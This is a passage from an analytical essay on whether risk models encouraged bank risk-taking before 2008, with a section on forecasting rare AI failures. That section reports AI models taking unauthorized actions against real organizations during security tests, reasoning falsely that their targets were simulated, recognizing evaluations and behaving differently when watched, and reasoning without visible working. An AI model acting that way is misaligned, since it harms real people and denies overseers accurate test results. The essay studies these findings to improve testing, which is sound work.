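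The comparison isn't perfect, because UBS had other reasons to treat the two differently. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it preferred securities it could sell to loans it would have to keep. Cheap internal funding also made low-yielding tranches unusually attractive. But the preference for securities also depended on a belief about risk, that UBS could still find buyers in a crisis. Given what else the board refused, it would probably have restricted the tranches if it had seen a realistic estimate of their losses.

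### Did UBS's staff believe the numbers?

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought the people who built UBS's positions relied on what they took to be strong risk control, and believed the bank was well protected even after the market began to fall. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely for a higher bonus, or that risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. UBS kept adding tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which supports the commission's view, because someone who expected large losses would have had good reason to stop.

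This finding calls for some caution because the regulator, though it made its own inquiries, began with a report that UBS's general counsel and internal auditors had prepared with help from outside lawyers and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The finding about bonuses is also narrow, since few people take risks solely for a bonus. UBS's pay system rewarded short-term profit, so a manager could sincerely think a position was safe and still have a strong financial reason not to look further.

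The bank had warnings. Some competitors had begun to cut back in the third quarter of 2006, and UBS's own research group published material that could have led managers to conclude that the subprime market was getting worse. But the researchers didn't expect AAA-rated securities to suffer, so their warnings didn't contradict the main reason for holding the tranches. Internal auditors came closer to challenging that reason when they told a risk committee that losses in a falling market can quickly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO and leave the AAA tranche exposed. The committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

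UBS looks mostly like a case of sincere trust, although its staff relied not just on a model but also on ratings, insurers, hedges and the assumption that they could sell. The risk reports were already based on these beliefs, so senior managers could read the reports carefully and still not see how much depended on the beliefs being right.

### JPMorgan's new model

People at JPMorgan had a much more obvious reason to prefer one model to another. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested money the bank didn't need for lending. Its synthetic credit portfolio held contracts whose value changed with how worried investors were about companies defaulting. Bruno Iksil traded the portfolio in London, and his positions were so large that other traders nicknamed him the "London Whale".

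In January 2012, these positions pushed the office over its VaR limit for four days in a row (Metrick, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, 2019). On January 30, the office switched to a new VaR model, which appeared to cut its VaR in half immediately. This ended the breach without the office having to sell anything.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the face value of the contracts in the portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Face value exaggerates the increase in risk, since some contracts offset others. JPMorgan wanted the office to use less capital, but the traders had found it expensive to sell their old positions, so they added new ones meant to offset them. The new positions did not offset the old ones well enough, and the bank lost about $6 billion.

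The new model contained serious mistakes. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the bank's task force, which found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data between them by hand. The bank's model reviewers noticed this before they approved the model, and asked the office to automate the process and fix another significant flaw. The office had not automated the process by the time the losses came to light.

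Reviewers then found an error in the formula that measured relative changes in default rates and correlations. The spreadsheet should have divided each change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. Since the sum is twice the average, every result was half what it should have been. For example, if an estimated default rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the formula gave an increase of about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%.

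The task force thought this error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and lowered VaR. It may not account for the entire fall in January, because the new model also used different methods and the error may not have affected every part of the calculation.

The size of the losses suggests that the problem went beyond the spreadsheet. Ina Drew, who ran the office, called one day's loss an eight-standard-deviation event. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* points out that, on the usual normal distribution, such a loss should happen once in several trillion years. If Drew's figure used half the true volatility, the loss was really a four-standard-deviation event, which a normal distribution would still produce only about once in 125 years.

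### Why the office wanted the model

The task force found that people in the office had pressed for quick approval of the new model. It saw some evidence that the reviewers had worked faster as a result and might have been more willing to overlook problems. The employee who ran the calculations reported to the person who had built the model, which made it awkward to question them. When someone found an error early on, staff treated it as a one-off and didn't look for others.

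But the office had been working on the new model since 2011, so it didn't invent it in January to get around the limit. Its traders and risk managers thought the old model overstated their risk, and they may have been partly right. The evidence suggests they wanted the new model both because they believed it was more accurate and because they needed a lower figure.

It is less clear how much the model contributed to the loss. The traders had already built a position large enough to break the VaR limit, so the new model can't be why they started building it. The limit might not have stopped them anyway. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and the traders kept going through most of them. The lower VaR removed one reason for senior managers to intervene, but they didn't act on the other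 reasons they had.

JPMorgan's own explanation emphasized people more. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) criticized the Chief Investment Office's judgment in the first quarter and noted that scrutiny had not kept pace with the growing complexity of the office's activities. The bank had discovered the errors in the new VaR model in early May and gone back to the old one. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the full report, acknowledged that regulators might see the facts differently.

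### Trusting a model and choosing one for its answer

The two motives are easiest to tell apart when a model produces an unwelcome result. Someone who sincerely relies on the model will reduce the position, or at least argue that the estimate is wrong and accept the result of an independent check, while someone who uses it as permission will look for a different model. UBS turned down lending that its managers considered risky, which fits sincere reliance. JPMorgan's investment office responded to a breach by adopting a model with a lower risk estimate, which fits the search for permission, although the office may have honestly believed that the old model was too strict.

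UBS staff rejected the harsher stress assumptions as unrealistic. They may have had good reasons, since nobody can plan for every imaginable disaster. But an institution that questions alarming estimates more than reassuring ones will underestimate risk, even if everyone in it is honest.

Suppose a bank's true VaR is 100 and the bank has two models, each with an even chance of producing 50 or 150. Each model is right on average. But if managers always find reasons to prefer the lower figure, they will report 50 three times out of four, and the average reported figure will be 75. They could defend each choice by pointing to real weaknesses in the model they rejected.

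## Why good results in normal times say little about rare failures

The usual protection against choosing a risk model because it gives the answer you want is a backtest, which compares the model's past forecasts with what happened. Backtests work reasonably well for losses that occur several times a year, but they reveal very little about the once-in-a-generation losses that ruin heavily indebted firms.

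### What the Basel backtest can detect

The Basel Committee required banks that used their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to backtest them. Under the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with its 99% VaR for that day. Every quarter, it counts the breaches, or days when it lost more than its VaR, over about the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 breaches over that period.

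Up to four breaches put the model in a green zone, where supervisors see little reason for concern. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where they ask questions and generally raise the bank's capital requirement. With ten or more the model is in the red zone and almost certainly has a problem. If each day's result is independent of the others, the chances of a green result are as follows:

| True breach rate | Expected breaches in 250 days | Chance of a green result |
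|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% |

A model that breaches twice as often as it should therefore passes almost half the time. The Committee pointed out that no single cutoff would catch most bad models without also failing many good ones. More data would help. With 1,000 days of data and a limit of 14 breaches, about 92% of accurate models would pass, but only about 10% of models with a 2% breach rate would. However, collecting that much data takes four years, during which a bank will probably change its positions and perhaps its model.

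If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank whose model passes with a 2% breach rate could correct the error by raising its VaR by about 14%. A more serious weakness is that the test counts breaches but ignores their size. Suppose two banks each have a VaR of 10 and three breaches in a year. One loses 11 each time, while the other loses 11 twice and 300 once. Both get a green result. A position that breaches its VaR only once in ten years would get a green result every year, however large that loss was.

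### Cautious on average, wrong in clusters

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, tested the VaR forecasts that large banks had made for their own trading. Manganelli (2001), an economist at the European Central Bank, summarized the findings in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*. The models were very inaccurate, but mostly because they overstated risk. Losses that exceeded the forecasts tended to come close together.

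Part of the apparent caution came from fees. If a bank loses 11 on its positions but earns 2 in fees the same day, its recorded loss is 9, which doesn't breach a VaR of 10. The Basel Committee had warned that fee income could hide a faulty model this way, and urged banks to also calculate what they would have gained or lost by holding their positions unchanged. Manganelli suggested another cause, that supervisors penalize banks for too many breaches but not for too few.

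These findings count against the idea that banks always pick the lowest estimate they can defend, since overstating VaR requires a bank to hold more capital. But a model can be too cautious on average and still fail in a crisis. Suppose a model has one breach in a normal year and, once every five years, a bad month with four breaches in 20 trading days. Over five years it has about nine breaches, fewer than the 12.5 expected of an accurate model, but in the bad month its breach rate is 20 times the intended rate. The Basel count doesn't detect this pattern because it treats four breaches in a month the same as four spread over a year. Four large losses in a month are far more dangerous for a bank with little capital, because it has no time to recover between them.

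Later evidence suggests that the best model for normal times may not be the best for a crisis. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, by Tran, Gilder and Joseph, studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 and also found that their internal models tended to overstate VaR. In normal conditions, simpler methods, including one based on the normal distribution, gave more accurate figures. During the crisis, a method that allowed for more extreme moves did better. A bank that chose its model by its results in the calm years could easily have chosen the wrong one for the crisis.

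### How much a clean record proves

The same arithmetic applies to any adviser with a good record. Suppose an adviser has handled n crises without a failure, and each had the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the rest. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

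Under the statistical rule of three, if a system handles n crises without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 50 crises handled well, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten crises is 46%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crises without a failure, or 2,500 years at one crisis a month.

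The 6% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Someone who understands how the adviser reaches its conclusions could have good reason to expect that. But their confidence would come mainly from this understanding, since 50 good results would be unsurprising whether the failure rate was 1% or 1 in 10,000.

The rule also sets the upper bound on the failure rate too low if the crises aren't independent. Suppose the 50 crises involved ten rivals, five crises each, and an adviser who reads a rival correctly once will do so every time. The record then amounts to ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 6% to about 26%. Running an AI system through the same scenario thousands of times has a similar limitation.

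No amount of old data can make up for a change in conditions. Suppose one crisis in 100 is severe, and an adviser fails in half of the severe ones but never in the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and it has a 78% chance of getting through 50 crises without a failure. If relations between two states deteriorate until one crisis in five is severe, the failure rate rises to 10%, although the adviser hasn't changed. A leader who trusted the adviser's record and took a harder line with the rival could cause that deterioration.

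### When a loss refutes the model

In August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean events expected once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that, under a normal distribution, a loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years, and one of 25 standard deviations about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, compared with about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years for the age of the universe.

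The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to make this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners had also described their loss as a move of many standard deviations. To apply it to the Goldman figure, suppose an analyst is 99.9999% sure that the normal model is right, and thinks that if it is wrong, a loss of that size occurs once in 1,000 years. After one such loss, the odds against the normal model are about 10¹²⁶ to 1.

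A defender of the bank could reply that real losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so the event was rare but possible. Dowd and colleagues dismissed this reply too quickly, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would be negligible. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years. That could explain one such day, but not several in a row unless the losses were connected.

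A simpler explanation is that the model's estimate of a typical move was far too low, as JPMorgan's probably was in 2012. If typical moves that week were ten times what the model assumed, the losses were only 2.5 standard deviations, which a normal distribution produces about one day in 160. Several such days in a row would still be unlikely, but a further rise in volatility could account for them. The Basel test might not have caught the problem, since four such days in a year with no other breaches would still give a green result.

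### Forecasting rare failures in AI systems

AI developers typically test a system on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to users who send it billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from the small test how the system will behave in deployment, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

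A test that records only whether the system failed throws away information, because a query that produces a safe answer today might produce a dangerous one in 1% of attempts. The researchers therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce the unwanted behavior. They convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that among the most dangerous queries, the score has a roughly straight-line relation to rarity:

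ln(1/n) ≈ a × s + b

Here s is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has more than a 0.1% chance of making the system misbehave, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance. If this trend continues, one query in 10,000 will have more than a 5% chance, and one in 100,000 will have more than a 13% chance. The developer can therefore expect a serious problem in a deployment of 100,000 queries, even if the system never misbehaved in the test.

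The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

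The extreme value method did better than a simpler one that fitted a normal curve to all the scores, much as a basic VaR model fits one to all trading days. The simpler method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time. When predicting how often highly dangerous queries would occur, it was typically off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, compared with six or seven for the extreme value method. Data on the most extreme cases in a test are much more useful for these predictions than data on typical ones.

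Jones, Tong and colleagues tested their method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, with queries of the same kind. They did not study what happens when users or circumstances change, so the method addresses the problem of too few trials but not that of new conditions. It also requires a clear definition of failure. Testers can recognize instructions for making chlorine gas, but would find it much harder to recognize bad advice about a rival's willingness to fight.

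Incidents in 2026 illustrate how much a measured failure rate depends on the conditions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 test records missed one of the four cases. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

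Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but nearly meaningless failure rate, because most of those records showed no sign of internet access. In one security test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It would be just as wrong to apply that 21% rate to ordinary use.

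An AI system could compensate for some of this if it recognised unfamiliar situations and lowered its confidence in them. The AISI incident isn't encouraging. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

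### When an AI system recognizes a test

A VaR model produces the same estimate whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI system that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Even a faithful AI delegate might recommend a bold threat in a war game just because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from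 almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models did.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 independent tests without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But if the system recognizes 96% of the tests and behaves differently in them, only the other 1,200 are evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 400. This is a worst case, because the system may only consider it possible that it is being tested, and even if it is sure, it may behave as usual.

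Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start said the setting was part of a benchmark of its behavior. For the previous version, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single setting.

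Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that models will behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

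It would be better to measure how much a system's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticized Anthropic for reporting little of this information about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had found that in 43% of audit records the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, but the company said little about how those choices changed.

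Reading what a system writes as it reasons can help show whether it has recognized a test, but if it never mentions one, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A system that can do this could also recognize a test without mentioning it.

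### What millions of simulated crises could add

AI systems have a great advantage over banks here because a developer can put the same system through millions of simulated crises. A bank cannot rerun 1998 with different positions, and no state will go through 30,000 real crises. Testers can replay a crisis many times while changing one detail, such as the rival's military strength or a mistranslated message, and see which changes lead to bad advice. They can also concentrate on severe crises, which are rare in the historical record. If an AI adviser handles a type of crisis badly and the simulation represents that type well, testing should reveal the problem long before a real crisis does.

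But a simulation's designers have to decide how the rival behaves, which crises to include and what counts as a good outcome. If they assume that rivals always back down from a firm threat, a delegate that recommends firm threats will have an excellent record over a million runs. Having another AI system play the rival may not help if both systems share the same mistaken assumptions about how governments behave. The rating agencies had a similar problem, since all of Standard & Poor's simulated scenarios depended on the same assumptions about defaults and correlation.

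Running more simulations reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong assumptions. Suppose 2% of real crises have a feature the designers left out, and the delegate always fails when that feature is present. Its real failure rate is then at least 2%, even if it never fails in a simulation. Testers can reduce this danger by having independent groups build different simulations and by checking the simulations against historical crises, though the delegate's training data may already include how those crises ended.

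Simulations are therefore much better at exposing a bad delegate than at proving a good one safe. A failure in a realistic simulation is a reason for concern even if the system seems to have detected that the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence, because the systems in their experiments often used bad reasoning to conclude that people were simulated, and a system could reason the same way in a real crisis.

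## How much of the risk-taking did the models cause?

Reassuring risk estimates were only one of many reasons banks had to take large risks before 2008. To measure their effect, researchers need cases in which the estimate changed and the other reasons stayed the same. Ideally, they would give a low estimate of risk to randomly chosen people and see whether those people stake more. The experiments with AI advisers and sham devices came closest to this and found weak effects at most, so the case for a licensing effect rests mainly on bank data.

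### What else could explain the borrowing

Pay is the most familiar alternative explanation. Traders who share in this year's profit but give nothing back after next year's loss gain from taking risks, whatever the model shows. If pay was the main cause, traders with short-term bonuses should have taken more risk than traders who had the same models but had to wait for their money. They should also have been willing to hold positions they privately thought dangerous, but Swiss investigators looked for evidence of this at UBS and found none. Coffee (2009), a law professor who testified to the US Senate, argued that pay gave investment bankers the motive to take risks and that permission to use their own models gave them the means.

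The expectation of a government rescue may also explain the risk-taking. Lenders who think the state will save a bank have less reason to charge it higher interest for taking risks, so we would expect the most borrowing at the banks that governments were least willing to let fail. This explanation fits Citigroup better than Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with little reason to expect public money.

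Cheap funding and competition should have encouraged borrowing for all kinds of assets, including those the models marked as risky. This can be tested within a single bank, where every department faces much the same funding costs and rivals. At UBS, managers turned down business they considered risky while the bank accumulated supposedly safe tranches, which is hard to explain by cheap money alone.

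If the housing boom was the main cause of the risk-taking, homebuyers and small lenders should have made the same mistake as the banks, and the boom did mislead many people who had never used a risk model. Calomiris (2018), in *Has Financial Regulation Been a Flop?*, traces the boom to political bargains that protected banks and favored risky housing loans, with low capital requirements as a hidden subsidy. This account better explains why lenders made so many bad mortgages than why a Swiss bank kept $50 billion of the safest-rated tranches built from them.

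Duffie emphasizes weak supervision of the largest banks' balance sheets. If supervisors held back because they lacked staff or political support, the models had little to do with it, and weak supervision is a rival explanation to licensing. If they held back because the banks' risk figures looked good, their inaction is an example of licensing.

The last possibility is that managers had already decided to take the risk and used a model to justify it. The order of events can help identify these cases, because a manager who relies on a model gets the estimate before setting the position, rather than setting the position and then looking for an estimate that permits it.

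### German banks and their own default estimates

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in Germany in 2007, when new international rules, Basel II, let banks use their own models to set the capital they held against loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. In their sample, 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted the new approach, but they accounted for about half the loans.

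The 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio and the process could take up to five years. In the meantime, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement didn't. It reported an estimated probability of default for both kinds of loan.

Suppose a company has borrowed from two of these banks. Bank A has already moved its loan to the new approach, and Bank B has not yet. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but a low estimate reduces the required capital only for Bank A. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them. For a typical loan, this reduced the required capital from about 6% of the unsecured amount to 5.2%.

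These estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Among the 25% of model-based loans that looked safest, the banks predicted that 0.06% would default within a year, and 0.53% did. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their model-based loans, an increase of 76%. Their estimates for loans still waiting to move to the model-based approach were not systematically too low.

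The new approach also led to more lending. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't. Large banks might have grown faster anyway, so comparing loans within each of the 45 banks is more informative. Loans in portfolios that had switched grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios that hadn't, and the result held when the researchers compared loans to the same company. Because both groups of loans came from the same bank, its pay system, funding costs and chances of a rescue can't easily explain the difference.

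Not all of this growth came from error. The regulators wanted banks to hold less capital against safe loans, and they set the new formula to require slightly less on average. Supervisors also tended to approve the best-performing models first, so the portfolios that switched early may have differed in other ways.

It's less clear whether the bankers believed their estimates. Behn and colleagues think the banks knew the real risk, because they charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which also defaulted more often. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They also found that the same company paid more on its model-based loans than on its other loans. A company's chance of default is the same for every lender, so it can't explain that difference, but collateral or other loan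 terms could.

Other evidence points more clearly to a motive. The bias was largest for the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, and banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company. The bias also seems to have entered through new loans. Estimates did not fall when an existing loan switched to the new approach, but loans made in the year after the reform did worse, relative to their estimates, than loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that bankers may have left unfavorable impressions out of the information they fed into the models, and a loan officer could do that without thinking of it as deception.

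The German evidence shows fairly clearly that a lower risk estimate leads banks to lend more, but it doesn't show that they lend more because they trust the estimate. A lower estimate freed up capital because the regulator accepted it, whether or not the bank trusted it.

### Low estimates from banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for the same motive in banks' VaR figures, using 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. A bank with an accurate 99% VaR should average about 0.63 breaches a quarter, however risky its positions, because a riskier bank should report a higher VaR. But when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. This comparison controls for lasting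 differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them.

A bank could lose capital and have many breaches simply because its model was bad. To distinguish this from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones of the Basel backtest. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would put it in the yellow zone, while a bank with five has less reason to avoid another. Banks just over the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Breaches tend to cluster, so some difference would be normal, but clustering alone probably wouldn't produce one this large.

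The timing makes it unlikely that this kind of underreporting did much to cause the boom. From 2002 to 2006, the banks averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter, so their VaR figures were, if anything, too high for the losses that occurred. The average rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The link between low capital and extra breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. Underreporting therefore probably helped banks keep existing positions more than it helped them build new ones.

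*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* found a similar pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Among banks in the same loan, those with less capital reported lower risk, especially when the loan was large, risky and opaque. Their estimates were also less closely related to the loan's price, which suggests that they contained less real information. In both studies, banks seem to have needed a low estimate before they produced one, as we would expect if the model was a pretext.

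### Calm markets before there were models

In the 1970s the economist Hyman Minsky explained financial crises in a way that doesn't require risk models, and he summed up the idea as "stability is destabilizing". After a crisis, lenders are cautious, and most borrowers can pay interest and principal out of their income. After years with few defaults, lenders accept borrowers who can pay the interest but will need a new loan to repay the old one. Eventually they accept borrowers who can pay only if the price of whatever they bought keeps rising. By then, a small fall in prices can start a wave of defaults and forced sales.

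Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on data from 60 countries, going back as far as 1800 and covering 259 banking crises. They measured each country's stock market volatility every year and compared it with its trend up to that point. After allowing for factors such as inflation and public debt, they found that long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, while the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest when they averaged volatility over the previous five years, where a 1% fall below the trend went with a 1.01% rise in the probability of a crisis. Given one country about to have a crisis and one that isn't, this signal alone would rank the first as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

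Data on borrowing are more limited. Danielsson and colleagues had figures on bank loans for 14 developed countries from 1870, on total credit for 37 countries from the 1960s, and on the leverage of financial firms for 31 countries only from the 1980s. All three tended to rise above their trends after a long calm.

Many of the 259 crises happened before any bank had a statistical risk model, so calm markets can be dangerous even without one. Models may still have strengthened the effect by raising borrowing limits when markets were quiet. The link between low volatility and crises did become stronger over time, as we would expect if they had. But Danielsson and colleagues point out that stock markets played a much smaller part in the economy before the First World War, so their volatility would have mattered less to banks.

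Minsky's account also makes it harder to say what would have happened without the models. A bank with no VaR system in 2005 would still have had several good years, and its managers might have concluded from them that it was safe to borrow more.

### Did the SEC let leverage rise from 12 to 33?

A widely repeated claim about 2008 would, if true, suggest that the models were the main cause of the risk-taking. The claim is that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limited investment banks to leverage of 12 to 1 until 2004, then let them calculate their capital with their own risk models, and that their leverage then rose above 30 to 1.

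Lo (2012), in *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, traces the claim to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, a former senior SEC official who had helped draft the original capital rule. That October, the *New York Times* reported that leverage at Bear Stearns had risen sharply, to 33 to 1, after the SEC loosened the rule. Several well-known economists and legal scholars then repeated the story. Lo thinks it spread because it fitted what people already believed about the crisis, so few checked it.

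The claim compares two different ratios. The 12-to-1 figure was a warning level for broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, and it counted only unsecured debt. It didn't even apply to the large broker-dealers, which instead had to hold capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them. The 33-to-1 figure was for a whole investment bank. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in 2009 that these firms had no explicit limit on leverage before or after the change. Its figures for four of the five large investment banks show that leverage above 30 to 1 was not new either:

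| Assets per $1 of capital | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Average | 29.1 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 30.6 |

Three of the four firms had more leverage in 1998 than in 2006. All four had more in 2007 than in 2003, but about 70% of Merrill Lynch's increase came in 2007, when mortgage losses were reducing its capital.

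Lo concluded that the 2004 rule did not change the restrictions on leverage. Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, replied that this was true only in a narrow sense. Before comparing its capital with the required minimum, a broker-dealer must deduct an amount for the riskiness of its assets. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let the largest firms calculate these deductions with VaR and other internal models instead of fixed percentages. The SEC expected the deductions to fall substantially, by about 40% according to an estimate that Kwak quotes.

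Suppose a broker-dealer has $10 of capital and deductions of $5, which leaves net capital of $5. If its model reduces the deductions to $3, its net capital rises to $7, although its assets haven't changed. The parent company can then move $2 of capital to another part of the firm. At leverage of 25 to 1, that $2 would support $50 of additional assets.

It's uncertain how much the investment banks used this freedom. SEC staff told GAO that the broker-dealers generally had not used the lower deductions to take larger positions of their own. Officials at one firm said it had reduced its deductions, but its aim in joining the program had not been to increase leverage, and its leverage probably rose later because of market conditions and business opportunities. Both groups had an interest in saying this, but Kwak, who didn't, also thought the effect might have been small.

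The 2004 rule is weak evidence for a large licensing effect. It gave model estimates more influence over how much capital a firm needed, and leverage rose afterward, but leverage had been just as high under the old rule.

### Firms that the same tools restrained

Goldman Sachs used VaR too, and its risk reports helped it get out of mortgages early. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row, Joe Nocera later reported in the *New York Times*. The amounts were small, but senior managers met to go through the positions and decided to reduce the bank's exposure. They could see the losses in the daily figures because Goldman valued its mortgage securities at current market prices.

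Goldman's leverage rose from 23.4 to 26.2 during 2007, so the warning changed what it held more than how much it borrowed. To shed risk, it also needed buyers, which it found among firms whose own estimates still showed little danger.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found a similar contrast among US banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had less tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may not account for all of the difference. But the finding counts against the idea that measuring risk generally makes banks reckless. The effect of a risk estimate seems to depend on whether someone has the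 authority to question reassuring estimates and to reduce a position when the estimate is alarming.

### How strong the case is in each instance

The case that models licensed risk-taking is strongest for the super senior mortgage tranches at UBS, because the same managers refused business they recognized as risky. The German lending data support a related effect, in which a bank takes more risk because a regulator accepts an estimate, whether or not anyone at the bank believes it.

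Licensing was probably one of several causes of the risk-taking at Long-Term Capital Management and the investment banks. The fund's partners sized their positions with a model, but they also wanted high returns, and lenders trusted their reputation. Adrian and Shin's data are consistent with low VaR loosening limits on borrowing, but they fit Minsky's account about as well. The investment banks' average leverage rose from 21 to 1 in 2003 to almost 26 to 1 by 2006. If they had responded to the SEC's rule as strongly as German banks responded to theirs, it would have risen to only about 23 to 1. The comparison is rough, because lending to German companies is a very different business, but it suggests that other causes accounted for more of the increase.

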